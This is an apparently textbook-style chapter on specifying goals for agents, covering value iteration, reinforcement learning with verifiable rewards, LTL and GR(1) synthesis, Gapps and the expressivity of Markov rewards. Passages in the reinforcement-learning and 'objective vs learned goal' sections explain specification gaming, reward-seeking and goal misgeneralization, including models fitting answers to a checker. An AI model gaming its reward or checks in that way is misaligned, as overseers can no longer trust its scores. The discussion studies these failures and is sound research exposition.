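In the mail sorter, each letter is a separate problem. Usually, though, an action also affects what the agent can do later, and the designer has to take this into account. Suppose for now that the cleaning robot has a perfect sensor, so it observes the state of the floor. It earns 1 point for each step that begins with a clean floor and loses 0.5 points each time it vacuums. Vacuuming cleans a dirty floor with probability 0.8, a clean floor stays clean, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

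Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can earn starting from state $s$. The best plan consists of a first action followed by the best plan from wherever that action leads. Written as an equation, this is the *Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The unknown $V$ appears on both sides. *Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with $V = 0$ everywhere, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new $V$, and repeating. The first three rounds for the robot are:

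| Round | Clean floor | Dirty floor, wait | Dirty floor, vacuum | Better action on a dirty floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | wait |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.22 | vacuum |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 0.91 | vacuum |

In round 1 only the immediate reward counts, so vacuuming seems not worth doing. Round 2 also counts the value of the clean floor that vacuuming may produce, which makes vacuuming worth $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.22$. The better action doesn't change after that, while the values approach 10 for a clean floor and 8.17 for a dirty one. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most 0.9 times its previous size, so after 50 rounds it is about 0.05.

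The robot's policy of vacuuming dirty floors follows from the rewards and the probabilities, without the designer specifying it. If vacuuming subtracted 8 points from the reward, the same calculation would produce a policy of waiting instead. With the unreliable sensor, the designer can apply the same equation to belief states, but there are infinitely many of them and the computation becomes much harder.

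### Answers that a program can check

A language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, has far too many possible states to list in a table. Designers instead score the answers the model produces and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In some fields, a program can check the answers and supply the scores, and the method is then usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these automatically checked outcomes as one reason reinforcement learning became central to recent reasoning models.

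*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes out its objective. Let $D$ be a set of questions $x$ with known answers $y^*$, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\; E_{(x, y^*) \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ R(y, y^*) \big]$$

where $R$ is 1 if the model's answer $y$ matches $y^*$ and 0 if it doesn't. Both the answer and the verdict are text and numbers inside a computer, so there is no sensor problem.

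*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this method famous. The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it without human-written solutions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. For programming, the reward came from running the code on test cases. A proof checker can similarly check proofs written in a formal language. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags.

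For each question, the model produced 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the format reward is the same for all, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them.

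Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model answered each question many times, producing over five million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem gave an accuracy of 86.7%. The model's solutions also became longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives, although the reward had no term for any of this. The reward had no term for readability either, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution.

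The wording of an objective can also encourage guessing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* points out that this happens when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 1% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" gets 0. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or mostly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. To find out, they let a model try each problem many times and measure Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, Pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

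Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model using DeepSeek's algorithm. On the 2025 AIME, the model's first-try score rose from 7.4% to 10.8%, but the share of problems it solved within 256 tries fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, or from 16 to 14 of the competition's 30 problems. On OlympiadBench, a much larger collection, a simpler training algorithm lowered that share from 78.5% to 68.7%, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

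Chen and colleagues explain the drop with a derivative. If the goal is Pass@k, the value of a small increase in $p$ is proportional to

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts rises with $p$ at a rate of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 256$, this rate is about 198 when $p$ is 0.001 and almost zero when $p$ is 1/8. The model makes eight attempts at each problem during training, so even one success suggests that $p$ is around 1/8 and that the chance of success in 256 attempts has almost no room to improve. Standard training still keeps working on such problems and concentrates the model on a few solutions. This is consistent with its objective, which is the first-try score.

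The algorithm for the other goal, solving a problem within many tries, gives nearly all the weight to problems with few or no successes in eight attempts. When every attempt fails, it makes those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. On the 2025 AIME, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose to 63.3%, while the first-try score was 9.9%, slightly below the 10.8% from standard training. A designer therefore has to decide which score matters before choosing between the two algorithms. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers also report which problems a model could solve before training but no longer can, because the first-try score can improve despite these losses. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

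The drop doesn't always occur. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised both the first-try score, from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the score within 256 tries, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The original model's 94.5% supports that claim for most of the problems, but the 2.4-point gain doesn't show where the new solutions came from. Chen and colleagues also found problems that the original model failed 256 times and the trained model solved. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it seems, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

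Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognize images, with some classes much rarer than others, then continued training it with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Further training on the common classes narrowed the range of images the network could get right. Training on the rare classes widened that range at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones. They argue that language models behave similarly. The gains show on unfamiliar kinds of problem, where the models have little to forget, but forgetting can hide the gains in mathematics and programming, which the models have already practised a lot.

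Chen and colleagues used a single training set and models of about one size, so their experiments don't show what happens in the largest models. They also warn that part of the improvement in first-try scores comes from models learning to present answers in the form the checker accepts.

The clearest limit is the need for a checker, which *SARL* (2026) describes as a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. Guo and colleagues had no reliable rule for judging writing. For general requests, they trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, but they used its scores only in the last 400 steps of training, because training on them for longer led to *specification gaming*, where a model scores well on the stated goal while failing the intended one. Specification gaming can also occur when a program checks the answers, if its test cases accept incorrect code.

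### The objective and the goal the system learns

Value iteration computes directly with the reward function. When a network is trained, however, rewards only adjust its parameters, so the network may not pursue reward at all. Turner (2022) makes this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward, and he doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

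In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the network led the robot to recognize rubbish, pick it up and put it away. If the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, it has no particular reason to try to get the button pressed, because training has never strengthened any tendency to do so.

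Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but most of what people want is something else.

He also rejects arguments based on convergence theorems, which guarantee that methods such as value iteration find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration covers every state, including those the agent has never visited, so a huge reward in a distant state eventually changes what the agent does where it is now. But an agent that learns by trial and error can learn only from what it tries, and a sensible agent won't try everything.

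Turner later added that the essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, as DeepSeek's does. The objection doesn't apply to a robot that runs value iteration on a stored reward function, because that robot does choose its actions to maximize the function. He also noted that he hadn't analysed language models that learn from text before any reinforcement learning begins. Such a model has probably been trained on a lot of text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing reward-seeking, which the rubbish robot had no chance to develop.

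Turner's point about red objects gives no more reason to expect the intended goal than to expect reward-seeking. Suppose the designer trains the cleaning robot in rooms where the dirt is always under the window. "Vacuum the dirt" and "vacuum under the window" then earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which goal the robot learns. In a room with dirt by the door, the robot might carefully vacuum the clean floor under the window. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

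Recent work on language models fits the idea that rewards mostly adjust what is already in a network. Nguyen and colleagues report that the trained models they studied behave much like a linear approximation around the original model, and that their internal features barely change. Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in reasoning and trained simple detectors to find them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points in training that were tested, so rewarding correct answers hadn't made incorrect reasoning easier to detect inside the model. Neither result shows what a model is trying to achieve, but both suggest that the starting model matters as well as the objective.

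A designer who accepts this objection to using the formal goal as a training signal still needs the goal to define success. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, a forum post, separates the states an agent steers towards from the measure by which someone judges the result. Training may produce an agent that steers towards states the designer didn't intend, but this doesn't change the measure the designer wrote down. The cleaning robot's utility function returns 0 in the room with dirt by the door, which tells the designer that something went wrong in training. Without a definition of success that also applies outside the training rooms, whether the robot had learned the wrong goal would be a matter of opinion.

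But the designer has to think of the right test. If no test includes dirt by the door, a robot that has only learned to vacuum under the window will pass.

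## Deriving a program from rules about its inputs and outputs

If a computer can use logic to derive the program from the goal, the designer doesn't have to think of the right tests, because the derivation covers every possible input. But the designer first has to state the goal as exact rules about inputs and outputs, and the derivation can take an enormous amount of computation.

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. A sorting program receives its whole input before it answers, but a printer controller or a cleaning robot has to act while more input keeps arriving. Suppose a relation $R$ determines which infinite output sequences $y$ are acceptable for each infinite input sequence $x$. *Church's problem* is to find a program $P$ that computes each output from the inputs so far,

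$$y_t = P(x_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

such that $R(x, y)$ holds for every input sequence $x$. The inputs are observations, the outputs are actions, and $P$ is a deterministic policy.

Finkbeiner (2016), in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, traces the history of the problem. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 for relations written in a certain logic, but for that logic the computing time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In 1974, Larry Stockmeyer called the search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". The outlook improved when researchers switched to *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences, which Amir Pnueli had introduced to computer science in 1977. It builds long statements out of short true-or-false ones, using these operators:

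| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,p$ ("next") | $p$ is true at the next step |
| $\mathsf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") | $p$ is true now or at some later step |
| $\mathsf{G}\,p$ ("always") | $p$ is true now and at every later step |
| $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ ("until") | $q$ is true now or later, and $p$ is true at every step before that |

The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes infinite sequences. A variant called LTLf describes finite ones, and it can express the cleaning robot's goal as "always eventually clean", or $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{clean}$. At the last step of the shift, "eventually" means "now" because no later steps remain, so the formula is true exactly when the floor is clean at the end.

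### The printer scheduler

Kupferman and Vardi (1997), in *Synthesis with Incomplete Information*, give the example of a scheduler for a printer with two users. At each step it reads the signals $J_1$ and $J_2$, which are true if the first or second user sends a job. It then sets $P_1$ and $P_2$, which tell the printer to print a job for that user. The scheduler must never print for both users at once, and it must eventually print every job:

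$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(P_1 \wedge P_2) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(J_1 \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,P_1) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(J_2 \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,P_2)$$

The symbols $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\rightarrow$ mean "not", "and" and "implies".

The formula doesn't count jobs. If the first user sends three, $P_1$ only has to be true once afterwards to satisfy the formula for all three. A program can also satisfy the formula by ignoring its inputs and alternating between the two users, as Finkbeiner points out for a circuit with the same rules. Such a scheduler would tell the printer to print even when nobody had sent anything, so an owner who wants to prevent this has to add a rule.

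A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one sequence of inputs and outputs fulfils it. It is *realizable* if there is a program that fulfils it whatever inputs arrive. Satisfiability does not establish that a scheduler exists, since even a printer that never prints satisfies the formula as long as nobody sends a job. A requirement to print each job in the step in which it arrives is also satisfiable, because the users might take turns, but it isn't realizable, because both users might send a job at once.

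A specification can also be unrealizable because it requires the program to predict its inputs. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) uses the formula $\mathsf{G}(r \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}\,g)$, where the environment sends requests $r$ and the system gives grants $g$. The system must give a grant exactly one step after each request, so it only needs to remember whether a request has just arrived. If the system controlled $r$ and the environment controlled $g$, the same formula would be unrealizable, because the system would have to choose $r$ first and the environment could then make $g$ the opposite.

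### From a formula to a program

The standard method treats the specification as a game between the program and its environment. The environment chooses the inputs, the program chooses the outputs, and the program wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the formula. A computer solves the game in four stages:

1. It translates the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads the inputs and outputs step by step and accepts the sequences that satisfy the formula.
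2. It makes the automaton deterministic, so that every sequence leads through exactly one series of states.
3. It uses these states as the positions of the game and finds out which player can force a win from the starting position.
4. If the program can, its winning strategy becomes the finished program. If not, the specification is unrealizable, and the environment's winning strategy proves it.

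For the printer, the automaton must track whether the first user, the second, both or neither has a job waiting. It also needs a forbidden state for when the scheduler prints for both at once. The scheduler wins if the game never reaches the forbidden state and each user has no job waiting at infinitely many steps.

A scheduler that always serves the first user when it can will lose, because if both users send a job at every step, the second user waits forever. Any other fixed choice based only on who is waiting has the same problem, since both users are always waiting and the scheduler always makes the same choice. The scheduler needs one bit of memory to record whose turn it is. Büchi and Landweber proved that in games like this, whichever player can win needs only a finite amount of memory, so a program with finitely many states can always implement a realizable specification.

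To detect an unrealizable specification, the computer works backwards from the positions that break a rule. It marks a position as lost if it is the program's turn and every move leads to a lost position, or if it is the environment's turn and at least one move does. Under the owner's demand for instant printing, the position where both users have just sent a job is lost, because the scheduler can either print both, which breaks the first rule, or leave one out, which breaks the new rule. The users can bring about this position at the first step, so the starting position is lost too and the specification is unrealizable.

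### The cost and how to reduce it

For a formula of length $n$, the automaton may need exponentially many states, because each state records which parts of the formula still have to come true. This first automaton can also guess what will happen later, which a program can't do. Removing the guesses requires tracking many possible guesses at once, which adds a second exponential and makes the total time doubly exponential. The function $2^{2^n}$, for example, grows from about 4 billion at $n = 5$ to about 18 billion billion at $n = 6$.

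LTL synthesis is *2EXPTIME-complete*, which means that doubly exponential time is enough for every formula and that some formulas need it, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) notes that the finite version, LTLf, is in the same class. Checking a finished program against a formula takes much less computation.

Restricting the formulas can save time. The most popular restricted language is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity". A GR(1) specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the system guarantees the following". Each assumption or guarantee describes the starting condition, relates one step to the next, or requires something to happen again and again. A computer can solve the resulting game in time that grows only with the square of the number of positions, but Finkbeiner warns that this number is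 usually at least exponential in the length of the description. The designer may also have to rewrite some rules. For example, GR(1) can't directly express "every job is eventually printed", so the designer adds a signal for "a job is waiting" and requires it to be false again and again.

The assumptions are useful for the cleaning robot. Suppose the environment decides whether each attempt at vacuuming works. Then the goal that the floor should be clean again and again is unrealizable, because every attempt might fail. With a success rate of 80%, ten failures in a row have a probability of only about one in ten million, but realizability takes no account of probabilities. The designer can add the assumption that there is always a later step at which vacuuming would work. This makes the goal realizable, though one solution is a robot that vacuums at every step and never reads its sensor.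 (Learning to satisfy a temporal-logic goal in an environment whose behaviour the designer can't describe is a separate problem.)

GR(1) has been used in chip design and robotics. In 2007, Bloem and colleagues wrote four assumptions and eleven guarantees for the circuit that controls access to a widely used type of data connection inside chips. From these, a computer derived working circuits for up to three competing devices, and later work reached the maximum of sixteen. In robotics, the LTLMoP tool lets a user draw a map and set tasks such as searching its regions, then turns the map and tasks into a GR(1) formula with the robot's sensor readings as inputs.

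Another way to save time is to look for small programs first, an approach called *bounded synthesis*. It raises the permitted number of states step by step until it finds a program or reaches the theoretical limit on program size. That limit is doubly exponential, but many realizable specifications have fairly small solutions.

### How well current tools do

Since 2014, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, SYNTCOMP. It ranks tools by the number of specifications they solve and the size of their solutions, according to Sakr, Sickert and colleagues' (2024) report on the 2018 to 2021 editions. In the 2025 LTL synthesis track, each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each of 1,586 specifications. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 (82%), and SemML solved 1,295.

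Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *SemML* that their tool, SemML, had earlier won the tracks for deciding realizability, which another tool, Strix, had dominated for years. SemML saves time by building only part of the automaton. The full automaton can be doubly exponential in size, but a small part is often enough to determine who wins. A machine-learning model predicts which moves are good and so which part to build first. The tool still has to find a winning strategy in the part it has built, so a bad prediction slows the tool down but doesn't lead to a wrong program. Křetínský and colleagues report that version 2.0 solves significantly more of the 2025 specifications than ltlsynt, Strix and their own earlier version.

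Language models now compete with these tools. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read each specification and wrote either a circuit that satisfies it or an environment that proves it unrealizable. A separate program, a *model checker*, then tried to prove the answer correct. If it found a sequence of events that broke a rule, the language model received that sequence and tried again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92%, after two rounds of corrections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the corrections, rising from 1,193 to 1,355. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning first, it solved only 123.

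The model checker guarantees that each accepted answer is correct, but a language model may never find one, whereas the standard method always does given enough time and memory. The researchers removed names and comments that might give hints, but the competition's specifications are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and the models could do worse on new ones.

The same models also wrote circuits meant to work for any number of users. No algorithm can solve that problem in general, or even check every answer, so the researchers checked each circuit only for particular numbers of users. Similar problems arise when signals can take values other than true or false. *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) deals with systems that have infinitely many states, where it can be undecidable whether repeating an action ever produces the desired result.

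### Inputs that the program cannot read

The printer scheduler reads every signal in its formula. Kupferman and Vardi then add a rule that the scheduler must never print a paper from the first user that has a bug in it. The signal $B_1$ is true when the first user's paper has a bug. The scheduler cannot detect bugs, so it can't read $B_1$, and its outputs can depend only on $J_1$ and $J_2$.

Suppose that for some sequence of inputs, the scheduler prints a paper from the first user. If that paper had a bug and everything else were the same, $J_1$ and $J_2$ would have the same values at every step, so the scheduler would still print it. To satisfy the new rule for every sequence of inputs, the scheduler must therefore never print any of the first user's papers. But the original rules require it to print all of them eventually, so no program can satisfy the whole specification.

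These rules would conflict even if the scheduler could detect bugs, since it would have to print a buggy paper eventually and also never print it. If we weaken the original rule so that papers with bugs no longer have to be printed, a scheduler that reads $B_1$ can satisfy every rule by printing the good papers and discarding the rest. By Moses's theorem, the scheduler can print a paper only if it knows that the paper has no bugs. A scheduler that can't read $B_1$ never knows this, so it has to refuse all the first user's papers, including the good ones, and the specification remains unrealizable for it.

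LTL synthesis stays 2EXPTIME-complete even when the program is missing information. An older method tracks the set of positions the game might be in, given what the program has read, and there can be exponentially many such sets. Kupferman and Vardi avoid the extra exponential with an automaton that reads a tree containing the program's response to every possible input sequence. The automaton can send copies of itself down different branches. With full information, one copy follows the branch for "job with a bug" and another the branch for "job without a bug". Kupferman and Vardi send both copies down a single branch for "job", so both have to accept the same outputs. This hardly changes the size of the automaton.

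So hiding an input from a single program can make a realizable specification unrealizable, but it doesn't put the problem of deciding realizability in a harder complexity class. Pnueli and Rosner proved that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether two programs that read different inputs can satisfy a specification together.

### Inputs that may be wrong

Treating the readings of a mostly accurate dirt sensor as unreadable wastes information. Velner and Rabinovich, in *Church Synthesis Problem for Noisy Input*, extend the game to cover errors. If the program can detect errors, the environment may send an "unreadable" signal in place of a real input, and the program wins only if it would have won with any real input there. If the program can't detect errors, the environment may change some of its earlier inputs at the end, and the program must win after every permitted change.

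For goals that a finite automaton can check, a computer can always decide who wins if the program detects the errors in its readings. If the errors go undetected and the limit on their long-run rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every goal. The problem is decidable again when the limit is 1, because any reading may then be wrong and the program can ignore them all. The cleaning robot's sensor errs between 10% and 20% of the time and gives no sign when it does, so a limit that fits it falls in the undecidable range.

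Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, avoid error rates altogether. The designer writes a main goal and a backup goal, and lists the inputs that may be wrong. The program may use all its inputs. It has to reach a step at which the sequence of events so far meets two conditions:

- the sequence satisfies the main goal if every reading is correct;
- it satisfies the backup goal however one changes the unreliable readings.

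If $\varphi_m$ is the main goal, $\varphi_b$ the backup goal and $U_1, \ldots, U_n$ the unreliable inputs, the program has to satisfy

$$\varphi_m \wedge \forall U_1 \cdots \forall U_n\; \varphi_b$$

In one example, a hiker wants to eat all the berries along a trail except the poisonous ones, which she may fail to recognize. Her backup goal is not to be sick at the end of the trail. If no medicinal herbs grow there, no strategy guarantees both goals. If herbs do grow there, she can eat every berry, pick the herbs and take them after the last berry. The backup goal rules out the simpler strategy of eating whatever looks safe and ignoring the herbs, which would work if her senses never failed.

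The method would only partly help the printer's owner. Suppose the scheduler gets an unreliable bug detector. "Print the first user's papers unless the detector reports a bug" works as a main goal. But if the backup goal is "never print a buggy paper", the scheduler again can't print any papers, because each one might be buggy whatever the detector reports.

Synthesis with a backup goal is still 2EXPTIME-complete. Hagemeier and colleagues compared three methods, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. A direct construction with the best possible worst-case time solved the fewest problems, and only very short hiking trails. A method that tracks sets of possible states has a triply exponential worst case, but it solved every trail up to the maximum length of 50. The best method overall translates both goals into a logic much like the one Büchi and Landweber used and passes them to an existing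 tool. Its worst-case time is the longest of the three and is not bounded by any fixed tower of exponentials. It took at most two and a half times as long as solving for the two goals separately. Hagemeier and colleagues suspect that it did best because the tool is very efficient and produces smaller automata. On this evidence, worst-case bounds are a bad way to choose between methods, although the tests covered only three families of made-up problems.

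They leave out probabilities partly because software errors often don't follow a known distribution. That is a good reason when the backup goal is about safety and nobody has measured the errors. The cleaning robot's error rates are known, though, so ignoring them discards useful information. A "clean" reading makes a clean floor more likely, but a worst-case guarantee must hold even if the reading is wrong.

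Later work tries to make such methods faster. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) applies on-the-fly construction, which builds the game only as needed during the search, to agents that can't read all their inputs. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) addresses sets of objectives that are unrealizable as a whole. Its prototype scaled well, but the paper leaves unreadable inputs to future work.

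### Gapps: compiling goals into circuits

*Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes Gapps, a compiler that produces circuits for controlling a robot. The usual method at the time was to search for a plan before acting, which could take too long in a changing world. Gapps does its reasoning in advance, so the finished circuit produces an action on every cycle within a fixed time.

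The robot has two parts. The perception part contains all the memory and turns sensor readings into conditions such as "facing the door". Getting these conditions from raw data is a hard problem, and Gapps takes them as given. The action part, which Gapps produces, has no memory and maps the current conditions to an action.

A goal can be to perform an action, to achieve a condition or to maintain one that is already true. The programmer also supplies rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. For example, to reach a place, the robot should turn to face it if necessary, and otherwise move towards it. The compiler applies these rules until only actions are left. The result is a list of conditions, each with an action, and the circuit performs the action for the first condition that is true.

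An action has separate fields, such as the speed of each wheel and the words to speak. A program for driving can leave the speech field open, so the compiler can combine it with a program for talking. But if a robot needs a hammer and a saw that are in different rooms, the programs for fetching them require different movements, and no action suits both. The programmer then has to add a rule for the pair, such as fetching the nearer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other.

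The programmer can rank goals that may conflict. In Kaelbling's example, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people, in that order of importance. Normally it pushes the block and satisfies all three goals. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it drops the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Kaelbling and Rosenschein add that once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing, even though the programmer didn't plan for this.

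Kaelbling used Gapps to write navigation programs for a mobile robot at SRI International, a research institute in California. She also reports a proof that the compiler is correct, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one from LTL synthesis. It ensures that any action the program specifies "leads to" the goal, which for a goal of achievement only means that the goal can still come true afterwards. A robot that sat still forever could meet this standard. Kaelbling wanted to require actual progress, which is easy to measure in sorting, but found no good way to define it for all tasks.

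The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the program has an action for every situation. Kaelbling and Rosenschein later extended Gapps to work backwards from a goal, using a description of what each action does. They tried this on three blocks, with the goal of getting block A on B and B on C within two moves. The resulting program correctly lets the robot take A off B at first, since there is still time to put it back. But it has no action for arrangements that need more than two moves. When none of a program's conditions is true, the circuit outputs an error signal, so the programmer may learn of the gap only when the robot is running. An LTL synthesis tool that finishes its search would report in advance that the goal is unrealizable.

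## Which goals can be written as rewards, and which can be learned

Synthesis tools need rules for what the environment can do, and Gapps relies on a programmer who knows what each action leads to. When nobody has that knowledge, designers usually turn to reinforcement learning and must express the goal as rewards. Standard learning algorithms are designed for a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, and some goals can't be written that way.

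### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. This is the *reward hypothesis*. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals it holds for. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, so an owner might prefer history A for certain to a coin flip between B and C. Their theorem has five conditions. The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

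- **Completeness:** given any two distributions, the owner prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if the owner prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that may give her A to the same lottery with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
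- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step $t$ to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$.

The four classic axioms guarantee a utility function $u$ on histories whose expected value ranks all the distributions. This is already enough for a reward of some kind, because the designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. But whoever computes that reward may have to remember the entire history. The fifth axiom removes this burden. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount factor $\gamma(t)$, both depending only on the step $t$, such that

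$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, $\gamma = 1$ gives a plain sum, and a step with $\gamma = 0$ ends an episode.

Suppose the owner wants the cleaning robot to empty its dustbin exactly once. If the robot waits on the first step, a remaining history in which it empties the bin once is better than one in which it never does. If it empties the bin on the first step, the order reverses. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse the order, so this goal breaks the fifth axiom. The designer can fix this by adding a count of past emptyings to the observation. The reward for emptying the bin is then 1 when the count is 0, −1 when it is 1, and 0 after that.

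The theorem covers goals defined over the agent's observations and goals defined over the designer's observations. In the second case, the designer has to send the agent its rewards. For example, suppose only the owner can read the counter on the dustbin. The reward she sends is Markov given her observations, but the robot may receive 1 for emptying the bin one time and −1 another time without observing any difference.

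Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the classic axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that their axioms concern goals, not the behaviour of those who pursue them. That is fair, but a designer who infers a goal from people's choices will inherit the inconsistencies. The completeness axiom is also open to question. Bowling and colleagues mention virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider impossible to compare, and having no preference between two things is not the same as being indifferent.

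### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the hypothesis by asking which desired behaviours rewards can express. In their set-up, a designer has to convey a task to a learning agent through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

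Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose the cleaning robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped so she can compare the two methods, and she doesn't mind which room gets which. Two policies are acceptable (vacuum the kitchen and mop the hall, or the reverse) and two are not (vacuum both, or mop both).

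Let $k_v$ be the total discounted reward the robot earns in the kitchen if it always vacuums there, and $k_m$ the total if it always mops there. Define $h_v$ and $h_m$ in the same way for the hall. The robot alternates between the rooms whatever it does, so the value of a policy is simply the sum of its two totals. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, $V^*$, then

$$k_v + h_m = V^* \quad \text{and} \quad k_m + h_v = V^*$$

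Adding these equations and regrouping the terms gives

$$(k_v + h_v) + (k_m + h_m) = 2V^*$$

The two brackets are the values of the unacceptable policies. Neither can exceed $V^*$, so both must equal it. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to vacuum both rooms or to mop both rooms.

Alice could require only that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable ones aren't equally good. That doesn't help here, because the two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones. It does help in other tasks, such as one where mopping both rooms is the only unacceptable policy. A reward of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping then ranks that policy last, but no Markov reward can make the other three policies equally good and still better than it.

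The two-room task can be written as a reward if the observation includes a memory of the method the robot used in the previous room. The robot then gets a reward of 1 whenever it switches to the other method. With a discount factor of 0.9, both acceptable policies earn $0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 9$ points, and the unacceptable ones earn nothing. A robot can earn 9 points only by switching methods at every step, and since it also switches rooms at every step, each room always gets the same method. Only the reward needs the memory, because the robot can follow an acceptable policy such as "vacuum the kitchen, mop the hall" by looking at the room it is in.

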